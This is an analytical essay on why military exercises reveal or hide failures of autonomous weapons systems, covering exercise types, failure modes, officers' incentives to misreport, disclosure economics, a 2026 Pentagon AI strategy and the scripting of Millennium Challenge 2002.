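# Why military exercises surface or suppress failures of autonomous systems

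## What military exercises are, and how an autonomous system fails in one

A military exercise is a planned activity in which real or simulated forces rehearse for war. Armed forces hold exercises to train people, try out ideas and test equipment, often all at once. Exercises range from a few officers with a map to events like Project Convergence Capstone 6, which the US Army ran in the California desert in July 2026. It brought together about 10,000 people and more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* (Borgeson, 2026).

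Much of the newer equipment in these exercises is autonomous. An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, selects or carries out some actions without a person directing each one. Examples include a drone that navigates by itself and software that matches weapons to targets. Exercises let armed forces see such a system fail when failure does less harm than it would in combat. Whether they learn anything depends heavily on the kind of exercise, and then on what people do about the failures they find.

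### Five kinds of event

Soldiers and officials use "exercise" for almost any activity with troops and a scenario. The official US definition, in the National Research Council's *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004), covers any manoeuvre or simulated wartime operation for training and evaluation. But what counts as success differs between training exercises, experiments, demonstrations, wargames and operational tests.

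A training exercise, such as the American-Japanese Orient Shield, builds skill at tasks the force already knows how to do. Vogt, Huisingh and Zimmerman (2021), in *The Exercise-Experiment (E-E)*, observe that most training exercises follow a planned sequence to an American or coalition victory, and that when a unit strays from the plan, the staff steer it back instead of stopping and replaying the action. Troops who keep stopping and restarting are not training the way they would fight. But a planned victory is poor evidence that a new drone would survive an enemy. The enemy in a field exercise may even be "imaginary or in outline", according to the National Research Council's glossary.

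In an experiment, the force tries something new without knowing what will happen, and it is allowed to lose. Vogt and colleagues describe an experiment as "safe to fail" and an exercise as "must not fail". According to the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's *MCWL/FD Experiment Process and Observer/Controller Handbook* (2017), an experiment may have succeeded even if the Marines lose the battle, and may have failed if everything works but the analysts collect too little data.

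Experiments also differ in how strongly they support a conclusion. The *Code of Best Practice for Experimentation* (Alberts and Hayes, 2002) describes a Marine battalion that reportedly received satellite navigation when it was new, had a few days to decide how to use it, and then went through its standard desert exercise. The book classes this as a discovery experiment, which helps generate ideas and weed out what plainly does not work, but has too few trials and too little control to establish cause and effect. To establish cause and effect, experimenters have to vary one thing, hold the rest steady and repeat the trial. Even then, they can refute a hypothesis but never strictly prove it.

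A demonstration shows an audience something that its builders already know works. Alberts and Hayes compare it to a school chemistry experiment, in which the organisers arrange the scenario and the participants so that the technology succeeds, and do not expect to learn anything new. In June 2026, US soldiers in the Philippines sent uncrewed boats ahead of an Army transport ship to look for threats and relay what they saw to people ashore. The event was closer to a demonstration than to the test described in the headline of Sampson (2026), *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise*. The boats escorted the ship for about six miles, and the people quoted on their usefulness are a soldier from the unit and an industry representative. This is not enough evidence to estimate how often the boats would fail. Alberts and Hayes report that the Pentagon has more than once moved a capability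 built for one demonstration into a very different setting, where it failed because nobody had properly adapted it.

A wargame needs no equipment. Players make the decisions of opposing sides, and rules, models or umpires determine the consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes how Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months in 1905 gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 were in operation by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, which exposed a real flaw in the plans. The Ministry also warns that a wargame can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable, and that no two runs will be alike because players choose differently. An autonomous system in a wargame is only an entry in the rules, as reliable as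 the person who wrote the entry assumed. A game can therefore show what happens to a plan if the drones lose contact, but not whether they will lose it.

In an operational test, ordinary users try a system under realistic conditions to determine whether it works in combat. The test normally follows developmental tests, in which engineers look for faults in a controlled setting. In the United States, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational tests and reports to Congress. The Pentagon's fast route for prototypes includes a compact version, whose rules appear in the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) web guide *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*. A test agency plans the trial, military personnel run missions from planning to aftermath, and the contractor helps as little as possible. Of the five kinds of event, operational tests give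 the best evidence about equipment, but only for the conditions the testers managed to create.

In practice, the labels overlap. Vincent (2026), in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, calls that event in Arizona both an exercise and a demonstration, and a spokesperson there said the command had come to test capabilities. At least 20 vendors took part, with between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept a drone. If one interceptor had all 30 opportunities and hit every time, its true failure rate could still be almost one in ten, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 15 opportunities, it could be almost one in five. To judge what an event proved, a reader needs to know the number of trials and who chose the conditions, whatever the event is called.

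### Who does what

The side under test is called the "training audience" in an exercise and the "experiment force" in an experiment. The opposing force consists of the units or players who act as the enemy. A red team also acts as an adversary but need not command any troops. It attacks a plan or a system, for example by looking for a signal that confuses a drone's sensors.

Exercise control is the staff who run the event, set its rules and can overrule its results. In the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's experiments, control works from a master scenario event list, a schedule of events that the staff feed into the exercise to "push the course of events onto a desired path". Observer/controllers go into the field with the units. They collect data, keep people safe and adjudicate, which means deciding what an action achieved, such as whether a shot hit. A "white cell" of people who know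 both sides' positions plays the headquarters and neighbouring units that are not there. The after-action review, held afterwards, is a discussion and report on what happened, why, and what should change.

In free play, each side chooses its own actions and either can win. In scripting, exercise control fixes events or outcomes in advance, or changes them during play to reach a wanted result. Most exercises mix the two and give one side more freedom than the other. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory wants "maximum tactical freedom" for the experiment force, while control directs the opposing force so that its actions serve the experiment's objectives. This is sensible for an experiment on a new radio, because there is little to measure if the enemy wins in the first hour, but it is riskier for an autonomous system, because an unexpected enemy move may be what makes the system fail.

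US Army Colonel Shaun Conlin, quoted in *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026), said that the 2026 event allowed much more free play than earlier ones. He said strict control had sometimes given too little feedback on whether something like the Army's new command network could withstand real combat.

### How autonomous systems fail

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) separates autonomy from AI. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine; AI is one means of carrying it out. So an autonomous system can fail with its AI in perfect order, because of a broken radio link or a careless operator. Five failure modes, or particular ways of going wrong, cover most of the ground:

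- The system identifies something wrongly, as when a US Patriot air-defence battery took a British Tornado jet for a missile in 2003 and shot it down.
- It breaks down in unfamiliar conditions: a detector that picks out drones against a desert sky loses them above the roofs of a town.
- It loses communications and then does the wrong thing: a scout boat out of radio contact carries on along its route, and the ship behind it takes silence for safety.
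- It interacts badly with another machine: two radars report one drone as two, and the command software sends both its interceptors after the same target.
- Its operators trust it too much: the software marks an aircraft as hostile, and a tired soldier approves the shot without checking.

Only the Patriot case is history. The other four are illustrations, loosely modelled on the kinds of equipment in Arizona and the Philippines.

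Engineers can find many identification errors at a bench with recorded data, but only if they think of the right conditions to test, which is hard to do. The Department of Defense accepts that it is unknown how "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot readily inspect, will perform in untested scenarios. Even a hundred successes in familiar settings may be weak evidence of how a system will perform in an unfamiliar one.

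Bad interactions and misplaced trust are harder to find in bench tests because finding them requires other machines and real people under pressure. Exercises ought to be especially useful here, but the Department of Defense describes its models and measures of how people and autonomous machines work together as not yet comprehensive or mature. Speed, the usual selling point, makes misplaced trust more dangerous because it leaves very little time to notice that the machine is wrong. The industry representative in Sampson's report praised the Philippine boats for cutting a commander's decision process "from hours to seconds".

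Even when a failure is visible, it can be hard to tell which component caused it. According to Vincent, vendors at Falcon Peak had to feed their sensor and targeting data into Lattice, command software from the company Anduril, and Lattice was also the baseline standard for measuring their products. If an intercept went wrong there, the fault could lie in the sensor, the interceptor, Lattice or the connections between them. Observers may be slow to suspect whichever of these they use as the standard.

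### From a failure to a repair

A finding is a statement, supported by what happened in an exercise, that a system or plan failed in a given way. It passes through five stages. Someone surfaces the failure, records it, circulates it to people who can do something about it, acts on it, and closes it. A finding is closed when the fault has been repaired and the repair has passed a new test. People can lose a finding at any stage without meaning to hide it.

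An exercise surfaces a failure only if it makes the failure happen where someone can see it. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory cautions that troops who lack confidence in experimental gear will not use it realistically. Flaws that appear only in hard use then go unseen, which makes the gear look better than it is.

Exercises can also fail to record what happened in enough detail. Alberts and Hayes describe an early experiment in which the participants changed their own organisation and working process partway through. The organisers reported this as a major finding, but they had no instruments to capture how the participants had done it, so later researchers had little to build on. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's rule for observers is "If it is not documented, it didn't happen." Memory is a poor substitute for records because, in the Laboratory's experience, participants remember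 selectively and are often biased for or against the thing under study.

Whether developers learn of a failure depends on whether soldiers have a way to tell them. At Cyber Blitz, an Army experiment that shared troops and a scenario with Orient Shield in 2019, soldiers gave feedback directly to the developers of each piece of equipment. Vogt and colleagues write that soldiers have no way to do this in ordinary training events. A whole battalion may therefore know that its drone keeps losing its way without the company that wrote the software finding out.

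Then someone with authority has to act. The UK Ministry of Defence says Grierson's wargame changed British mobilisation plans largely because one of its architects made sure that the results came up in Parliament. Few findings have an advocate like that. Decision makers can also legitimately and openly choose to leave a fault alone. A 2019 Army directive, which DAU reproduces, notes that they may accept risk to field new technology sooner.

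The same directive describes the cycle as "test – learn – fix – test". The last test is easy to skip because by then everyone believes the problem is solved. If a system keeps learning after delivery, passing that test once may not be enough. A 2023 declaration on military AI, endorsed by 58 states according to the Department of Defense, calls for checks that continued learning has not degraded critical safety features.

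Small losses at each of the five stages compound. If each stage kept four findings out of five, only about one in three would ever be closed. These numbers are invented, but they show how a force full of honest people can keep meeting the same fault. Such losses also make bad faith hard to diagnose from outside, since a missing finding looks the same whether someone buried it or forgot to write it down.

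### Which cases become known

Outsiders learn about lost findings mainly through leaks, official inquiries and declassified records, each of which gives an unrepresentative sample. Leaks depend on an insider being angry enough to speak out. Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US experiment, became famous because the retired general who led the opposing force complained in public. Inquiries usually happen only after deaths or a scandal. Declassification is slow, so the released records cover old weapons more than current AI. The UK Ministry of Defence says the findings of Cold War wargames seldom became public, for political reasons or because they were classified.

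Good news has its own filter. Armed forces publicise their demonstrations, and historians remember a wargame like Grierson's partly because events bore it out.

Nobody can compute a rate of suppression from the public record. Ten known cases might be ten out of twelve or ten out of several thousand, and failures that staff recorded and developers fixed may leave no public trace either. The known cases are still good evidence of how findings get lost, since one well-documented case proves that a mechanism exists, but they can't show whether suppression happens more often to autonomous systems than to tanks.

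## Who gains and who loses when an exercise shows a failure

An armed force is usually better off when a failure happens in an exercise than when the same failure happens in combat. But the people who decide whether to hold the trial, record the result and pass it on often have a budget, a career or a contract that depends on the outcome, and some of them lose more than they gain when an exercise shows a failure.

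### What a bad result costs each party

The programme office manages the development and purchase of a system, and its head answers for cost and schedule. A failure usually hurts both. DOT&E warned in its *FY 2005 Annual Report* (2005) that these pressures were driving managers to buy a significant part of a system before the Pentagon had committed to full-rate production. Buying early makes hidden faults more expensive to fix. An engineer can correct a navigation error in a prototype in an afternoon, but once two hundred drones are with their units, the same error means a recall, and the manager who asked for one more trial has wrecked the schedule. The office often has to pay for the trial as well. After Congress objected to the rising prices that test ranges charged their customers, the Pentagon moved about $580 million into the ranges' own budgets in 2005 to lower those prices.

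A failure's effect on the vendor depends on who sees it. A failure in the company's own workshop provides useful engineering data, but one in front of the customer can lose it a contract, and at a shared event like Falcon Peak rivals can see it too. When the press reports failures, as it did with those in the US Navy's 2025 drone-boat trials, investors also learn of them. The size of these losses is mostly guesswork, since companies seldom publish why they lost a sale. Vendors do gain from each other's failures, so a company may favour hard tests for its rivals.

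A commander who lends troops to a trial mainly wants them trained. In 2005 the "war on terrorism" had left very few troops available just for operational tests, so the services' test agencies attached tests to exercises wherever they could. DOT&E considered the combined test teams generally effective, but complained that "too often test objectives are sacrificed in the interest of training objectives", particularly in naval exercises. Tests went unfinished, test programmes ran longer and decision makers got their information late. DOT&E gave no count of the lost tests and had an interest in protecting test time, so its complaint is better evidence that the conflict existed than of how common it was.

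An exercise can suppress a failure without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a ship has one afternoon left at sea, and the testers want a fifth run of a drone that has already failed four times. The captain's superiors will ask whether the crew can fight a fire on board but are unlikely to ask about the drone, so the captain has a reason to spend the afternoon on a fire drill instead.

The soldiers and sailors who will use the system in war gain the most from a bad result. DOT&E discovered that some vehicle armour had reached troops without formal testing, and the armour proved ineffective when the Army tested it. Records also showed that some protective vests had gone to troops despite failing the acceptance criteria, and the Army and Marine Corps recalled roughly 18,000 of them. DOT&E had not been overseeing the vests because they cost too little to count as a major programme. A small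 piece of AI software could escape oversight in the same way. DOT&E noted even then that software from small programmes could largely determine what a major weapon could do.

Testers are the only party whose job is to find failures, but their incentives are biased too. People blame them for missing a fault but rarely for delaying a good weapon by a year, so they always have a reason to ask for one more trial. Programme managers know this and may discount what testers tell them. Testers also risk retaliation or impatience from their superiors, and an office that reports unwelcome results can lose staff, as DOT&E did in 2025.

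A bad result gives a member of Congress grounds to question a programme, but it may also threaten a factory in the member's district. Congress can make findings more likely by ordering tests that nobody in the Pentagon had an interest in holding. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2003 directed DOT&E to assess the computer security of systems already in service. DOT&E then added such assessments to selected exercises for units returning to Iraq and briefed the results to the Secretary of Defense. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent two messages to the military's major commands, based partly on their findings.

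### False reports in the US Army

Officers who have a reason to hide a failure may not hide it. Some of the best evidence on what they do under this kind of pressure comes from *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), which examines how officers report on duties they have not had time to carry out. Wong and Gerras wrote it as retired Army officers working at the US Army War College.

Wong and Gerras started from a 2002 War College study, which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Since units could rarely admit to skipping any of it, somebody had to be sending in false reports. Wong and Gerras talked to "scores" of officers and some civilians, including captains at two bases, majors at a third, Pentagon staff, and former battalion and brigade commanders. The officers tended to deny at first that they had ever reported anything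 untrue. After about 20 minutes they would begin to hint that they had, and then admit it. One captain described squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times to produce a certificate for each member. Another had reported for months that 90 percent of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing that they would all break down if anyone ordered them to move.

In the example closest to a weapons test, American officers had to rate the readiness of foreign partner forces. A colonel explained that the ratings fell to red when a new American unit arrived and rose to green as that unit prepared to leave. Each commander was in effect grading his own work. A programme manager who reports on a drone's progress is in much the same position, and may also have moved to another post by the time the drone is used in combat.

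The people who received the reports often knew they were wrong. Several Pentagon staff officers told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust the compliance data, and one had submitted similar data before moving to headquarters. This pretence hurts commanders who tell the truth, because one who reports 85 percent looks like a poor leader if every other company reports 100 percent. One officer said that colleagues behave like "vultures" towards anyone who has left himself exposed.

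Paperwork alone can suppress a report. Units in Iraq and Afghanistan had to produce a set of slides for every contact with the enemy, and a senior officer said that some units did not report contacts as a result. Soldiers who would leave a firefight unreported to avoid making slides would probably do the same for a drone that flew off course and came back.

The study has serious limits. Wong and Gerras ran no survey and counted nothing, so nobody can calculate from their work what share of officers lie, or how often. Army Times described the material as "anonymous anecdotes". The researchers also pressed people who had first denied lying, which may have produced some exaggeration as well as candour. The study also deals mostly with administrative compliance. One officer insisted that reports of enemy contact and casualties are quick and accurate because everyone understands their purpose.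 If that officer is right, officers would honestly report that a missile had missed its target, and would falsify only paperwork such as the form certifying that they had read the safety manual.

That is a fair objection, but one of the study's own cases counts against it. A roadside bomb injured a platoon leader and his replacement, and the Army required an assessment for possible brain injury. A captain falsified the distance between one of the men and the blast so that nobody would order an evacuation and leave the platoon without a leader. The captain lied because of what the report was for. A failed weapons test can put an officer in a similar position, because an honest report can lead to something, such as the programme's cancellation, that the officer sincerely believes will get soldiers killed.

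### What outsiders can learn from silence

Lying is also unnecessary much of the time, since people can simply not mention a bad result. Economists have studied when this works.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer should assume the worst about it, and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

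Economists call the process unravelling. Suppose ten vendors' drones each have a different test score from 1 to 10, and a buyer knows that every vendor has a score. If all ten stay silent, the buyer assumes the average, 5.5, so vendors with a 6 or higher gain by showing their scores. The average among those still silent is now 3, so the vendors with 4 and 5 show theirs, and so on until only the vendor with a 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing. The buyer learns every score without any rule that forces disclosure.

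This depends on the buyer knowing that a score exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's earnings. In Dye's model, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes it, a manager may have no evidence, and one who has evidence can pretend to have none. Shareholders therefore can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

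A small example shows how much this protects a bad weapon. Suppose that a system is good with probability 0.5, and that a test took place with probability *q*, whether or not the system is good. The test always gives the right answer, and the programme office shows only good results. An outsider who hears nothing could be looking at a system that nobody tested or at one that failed. Silence therefore has a probability of 1 − 0.5*q*, which is everything except a test with a good result. The system is both good and untested with probability 0.5(1 − *q*). Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the system is good, given silence:

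(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

If outsiders know that a test always takes place, *q* is 1 and the chance that a system is good when the office announces nothing is 0, so silence is as damaging as a published failure. If *q* is 0.5, the chance is one third. In a batch of 1,000 systems, testers would try 500 and find 250 good ones, which the office would announce. That leaves 750 systems with no announcement, 250 of them good. If *q* is 0.1, the chance is 0.47, only slightly below the outsider's initial 0.5. A programme office therefore benefits from hiding a failed test when outsiders cannot tell whether one was held, because it can get nearly the same treatment as an office that never held a test, without lying.

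The benefit of hiding a failure also depends on how sure the official who decides whether to field the system must be that it works. An official who requires a 90 percent chance will never approve a system with no reported test result, but one who requires only 40 percent will do so whenever fewer than a third of systems are tested. Hiding a failure is therefore more useful when tests are rarer or officials are less demanding.

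The example assumes a perfectly sceptical outsider, but real people seem to be more trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which people with information tended to reveal it when it was favourable and withhold it when it wasn't. Many of the people they were playing with were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Members of Congress do not get repeated feedback on whether officials who said nothing about a drone programme were hiding something, though they might find out once, years later, in a war.

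The example also assumes only one test, but a team that can run many trials in private and show only the best one has a further advantage. Suppose a poor system completes its mission one time in five. In ten attempts, it has an 89 percent chance of at least one success, and a video of one success looks the same whether it followed nine failures or none. Private trials can also have a benefit. According to *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023), the economist Emeric Henry showed in 2009 that people who do their research covertly may do more of it, because they have to overcome the suspicion that they are being selective.

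Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found, in a later model, that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received any information. For a weapon, this means outsiders could learn a good deal just from knowing that a test took place, even if the result stayed classified. The finding is also part of the argument for pre-registration, in which testers record a test and its criteria before running it.

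### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, deliberately changed many of these incentives. On 9 January 2026 the department issued three coordinated memoranda, including its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert for contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the memoranda as an agenda of "wartime speed".

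In it, Hegseth launches seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including one to develop AI agents for battle management. The project leaders must demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research, and the intended users must hold a first demonstration within six months. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office measures how quickly the projects deploy their systems and complete each cycle of work. It also ranks a wider group of AI efforts "by speed and impact". Vendors must be able to deliver their latest AI models within 30 days of public release, which is to be a "primary procurement criterion". By the time a two-month formal test of a model ends, the troops may already have replaced that model.

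Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" alongside contracting and hiring under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers". He probably means that tests are blockers, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though the wording could also mean that something is blocking the tests. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

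The strategy's most quoted idea is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the match between what a system does and what people intend it to do. If Hegseth meant this, he was telling the department to accept some misbehaviour from AI in the field. But he did not define the word, and the surrounding passage is about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement between offices. Under either reading, officials who want to field a system with doubtful results can cite the sentence, while those who want to delay it have to argue against it.

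Commanders also have new reasons to want good news. Exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI" face a review of their funding. A commander can satisfy that rule with an AI system that performs badly, but would be much more comfortable using one that appears to perform well. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink tells every leader to "dismantle barriers" and calls success "not optional".

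The effect on disclosure is mixed. The monthly schedule helps because everyone knows when a demonstration is due, and a project leader with nothing to show will look bad. The seniority of the audience is less helpful, because a leader who has to face the deputy secretary every month has good reason to choose easy conditions. Waivers of formal tests lower *q*, and a greater appetite for risk lowers the threshold for staying silent.

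### The case for failing early and often

Hegseth also wrote that in these projects "failure accelerates learning and improvement", and he wanted feedback from operators "within days not years". The argument behind this is strong.

Delay can also harm troops, who must fight with the old system while the new one waits for its test, and the old one may be worse. This trade-off was no longer hypothetical by 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. The organisation around such systems is also growing quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

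Frequent trials can also find faults that a formal test is too short to find. If a fault shows up in 2 percent of missions, a formal test of ten missions has an 18 percent chance of producing it at least once, while 200 cheap field trials have a 98 percent chance. Even if soldiers report only one failure in ten, the field trials have a 33 percent chance of producing at least one report of the fault, compared with 18 percent for a formal test that records every failure.

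The better argument, to my mind's-eye view of a programme manager, concerns incentives.

If a system's future depends on one large test, everyone involved has a reason to postpone the test, soften it or dispute the result. Small weekly trials make it easier for people to be honest about a failure, because a single one does little harm to anyone involved. In 2005 DOT&E, the office with the most to lose from a shift away from formal tests, accepted part of this reasoning. It called frequent demonstrations of integrated software, starting early in development, "key" to getting the software ready for operational testing and for the field.

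But the 200 trials have to include the conditions in which the system fails. If the fault appears only under jamming and nobody jams the signal, 200 trials won't reveal it. Ten trials under jamming would almost certainly expose a fault that occurs in half of them. Formal testers are useful because they insist on such conditions when everyone else would prefer easier ones.

Failure must also carry little penalty in practice. Hegseth directs that future funding depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects missions. None of the measures named in the strategy counts faults found or repaired. A project leader who reports twelve serious faults in a month gets no credit for them in the ranking, even though that may be excellent work.

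The two views lead to different predictions, so evidence could show which is right, although the strategy cites none. The most direct comparison would randomly assign similar software updates to frequent field trials or to a formal test, then count the serious faults found after fielding. Without random assignment, officials will send the simple, low-risk systems to field trials, which will then look safer than they are. The comparison should also measure cost and repair time, since quick repair is a large part of what advocates of speed promise.

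A cheaper study could plant known, harmless faults in test versions of the software and see which route finds more of them. Researchers could also compare what soldiers and project leaders report with what the machines' logs record. If failure now carries little penalty, the reports and logs should roughly agree, including in the months when the deputy secretary is watching. If soldiers and project leaders report much more success than the logs record, or if reported success climbs just before a manager changes jobs and drops when the successor arrives, the frequent trials have reproduced the pattern the colonel described in the readiness ratings.

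## Scripting: how much freedom the opposing side is given

The people who run an exercise can prevent a failure by limiting what the opposing force may do, so that nobody has to hide it afterwards. They often have decent reasons for doing so, which makes scripting hard to judge from outside. The best-documented case is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise in which the commander of the opposing force complained in public.

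US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the American services to fight together, ran Millennium Challenge 2002 in July and August of that year. The Pentagon spent $250 million over two years to stage it, according to an Army Times article reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). The U.S. Naval Institute's *World naval developments war game raises questions* (2002) describes it as largely a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff give orders and computers simulate most of the forces, and reports that it involved 13,500 people. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. The American side, Blue, faced a regional power, Red, whose troops held disputed islands in the Strait of Hormuz.

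Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the commander of Red's southern forces. He set out his objections in a secret report dated 12 August 2002, three days before the exercise ended. The Pentagon released part of the report 22 years later. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) goes through each limit on Red and rates how much it would distort a judgement of the ideas under test.

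### What Joint Forces Command set out to assess

The main idea was "rapid decisive operations", in which American forces would use better information to win quickly. In a supporting idea, effects-based operations, commanders would combine force with diplomacy, information and economic pressure to produce chosen effects on the enemy. Another, operational net assessment, was a database and analysis of the enemy meant to help commanders predict those effects.

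Van Riper reviewed six statements of the exercise's purpose. The exercise directive set two different tasks, to "demonstrate and assess" rapid decisive operations. The command's analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. Rejection is not on that list, so the command could have called almost any result a success. Its commander, General Kernan, had also told reporters before play began that the exercise was "the key to military transformation", so a junior officer on the control staff could have guessed which side he hoped would win.

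### The strike of 27 July

Blue sent Red an ultimatum with eight demands and a deadline of 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July. Van Riper expected Blue to attack at that hour. He had tried twice to open talks. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack over land, with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and saw no reaction from Blue. When a second group of Blue amphibious ships came through the strait early the next morning, he struck first, with aircraft, ships and missiles.

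Blue had relied on intercepting Red's communications, but Van Riper sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights from the control towers instead of radio. Blue still had clues, including an assessment dated 15 July which noted that Red's training looked like practice for hitting a major American ship with several kinds of missile almost simultaneously. It would have been useful to spend the rest of the exercise examining why Blue's commanders did not act on this, since operational net assessment was meant to predict such attacks.

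The National Security Archive's *Rigged war game exposed US vulnerability low tech warfare* (2024) describes a battle group beaten in ten minutes by attacks from commercial ships and other unconventional means. Van Riper, however, writes that Red's small boats, fishing vessels, mini-submarines and captured freighters had "minimal effects". The damage he describes in detail came from missiles.

A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare, who had commanded a unit that teaches sailors to fight fires and control flooding, assessed the damage from the hits. He judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. Exercise control allowed four losses, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It also listed as fully operational some ships that he had judged destroyed or out of action. According to Van Riper, control had arrived at its figure by asking for the "minimal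 ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". The results control announced differed from the simulation's throughout the exercise, for air and land forces too.

Some of the damage did come from a fault in the simulation. The linked computer models did not let certain Blue missiles shoot down missiles that Red had launched from aircraft. After the fault was found, the expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile. This was the correction most favorable to Blue, because in a real battle some of those missiles would probably have got through. It saved one ship, the cruiser Antietam.

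Red may have had a bigger advantage in the starting positions. Control skipped Blue's deployment and placed a carrier group and an amphibious group in the Gulf when play began. Van Riper objected because he had wanted to lay mines and fire on the ships as they arrived. But skipping the deployment also put the fleet within reach of his missiles without a fight, and an admiral who expected a war might have kept the carrier further out. Blue also had advantages, including weapons that did not yet exist in 2002. Its ships fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy would have owned in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Van Riper advised against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in missile defence.

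So the strike is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It shows that a fleet in that position, commanded in that way, was in serious trouble in that simulation. A second run with the carrier outside the Gulf would have shown how much the outcome depended on position.

### How control took over the enemy

From the start, Red could not begin a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. Control explained that Blue had too few staff and simulation operators to work around the clock. Control rewrote the night rules on 28 July and again on 29 July, when the version for land forces read "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may."

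On 29 July the exercise director also began to send orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff, because Blue had not yet created the conditions for its landings and Red's simulated forces had to match live events with real troops. In one message that Van Riper reproduces, control specified which of Red's air-defence batteries would switch on their radars, so that they could "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If the strikes failed, control would switch the batteries off. The staff also planned a safe corridor past Red's coastal missiles. Software that recognises enemy radars would have scored very well that night, because control had ordered Red to let Blue find them.

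The same day, Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded Red's mainland. The director refused, saying this did not fit the character of the Red commander. Van Riper countered in his report that the character, as designed, was clearly willing to use chemical weapons in that situation. When Red's side asked again on 1 August, control refused, this time saying that Blue would need to respond with measures too highly classified for the exercise. Either reason might have been sound, but the change of reason makes the first look less like the real one. Two days later, Blue's senior mentor, Van Riper's counterpart on the American side, took over deciding where Red's chemical weapons were.

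By 5 August Blue was planning to attack four islands but could not gather enough force against the defenders. Control told Red to script a surrender on two of the islands. Van Riper offered three explanations for Blue's difficulty: the designers had made Red too strong, Blue's database had not helped it concentrate its forces, or the simulation had left Red with more troops than it should have had. Only the second would be evidence against the ideas under test. The surrender made it much harder to find out which explanation was right.

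Control intervened in the same way when Blue could not find Red's commander in the simulation. From 5 August the staff supplied a location for him each day, until a special-forces raid killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

Another raid shows how scripting can create false evidence that a tool works. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander presented a planned attack on a terrorist group as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information behind the plan had come from a special-operations cell within exercise control, and staff later worked backwards to connect it to the database. Officers could credit an AI planning tool with a success in the same way, and they might sincerely believe that the tool had found the target.

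### Joint Forces Command's defence

In an e-mail that Army Times obtained, Van Riper complained to colleagues that the exercise was "almost entirely scripted to ensure a Blue (friendly forces) 'win'", according to a news story reposted by the blog Life During Wartime (2002). Joint Forces Command later conceded much of this, writing in its own report on the exercise that the opposing force's free play "was eventually constrained" (quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*).

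Yet the command's spokesman, Navy Captain John Carman, said that the exercise had properly validated all the major concepts and that recommendations on doctrine, training and procurement would go to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. iiab.live's *Millennium Challenge 2002*, an older copy of the encyclopedia article, reports both statements.

The scripting is easier to defend than the claim of validation. Real paratroopers and Marines had landing dates, with aircraft and ranges booked for them. If the simulated fleet had stayed sunk and the simulated air defences had stayed up, the live landings would not have fit the scenario. Thousands of people would have had little to do for the remaining two and a half weeks, and the command would have lost any lessons about running a joint headquarters. Some constraints were more mundane. For example, Control refused to let terrorists shoot down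 one airliner carrying Blue troops or supplies because the computer that scheduled the deployment had too little memory to recalculate it.

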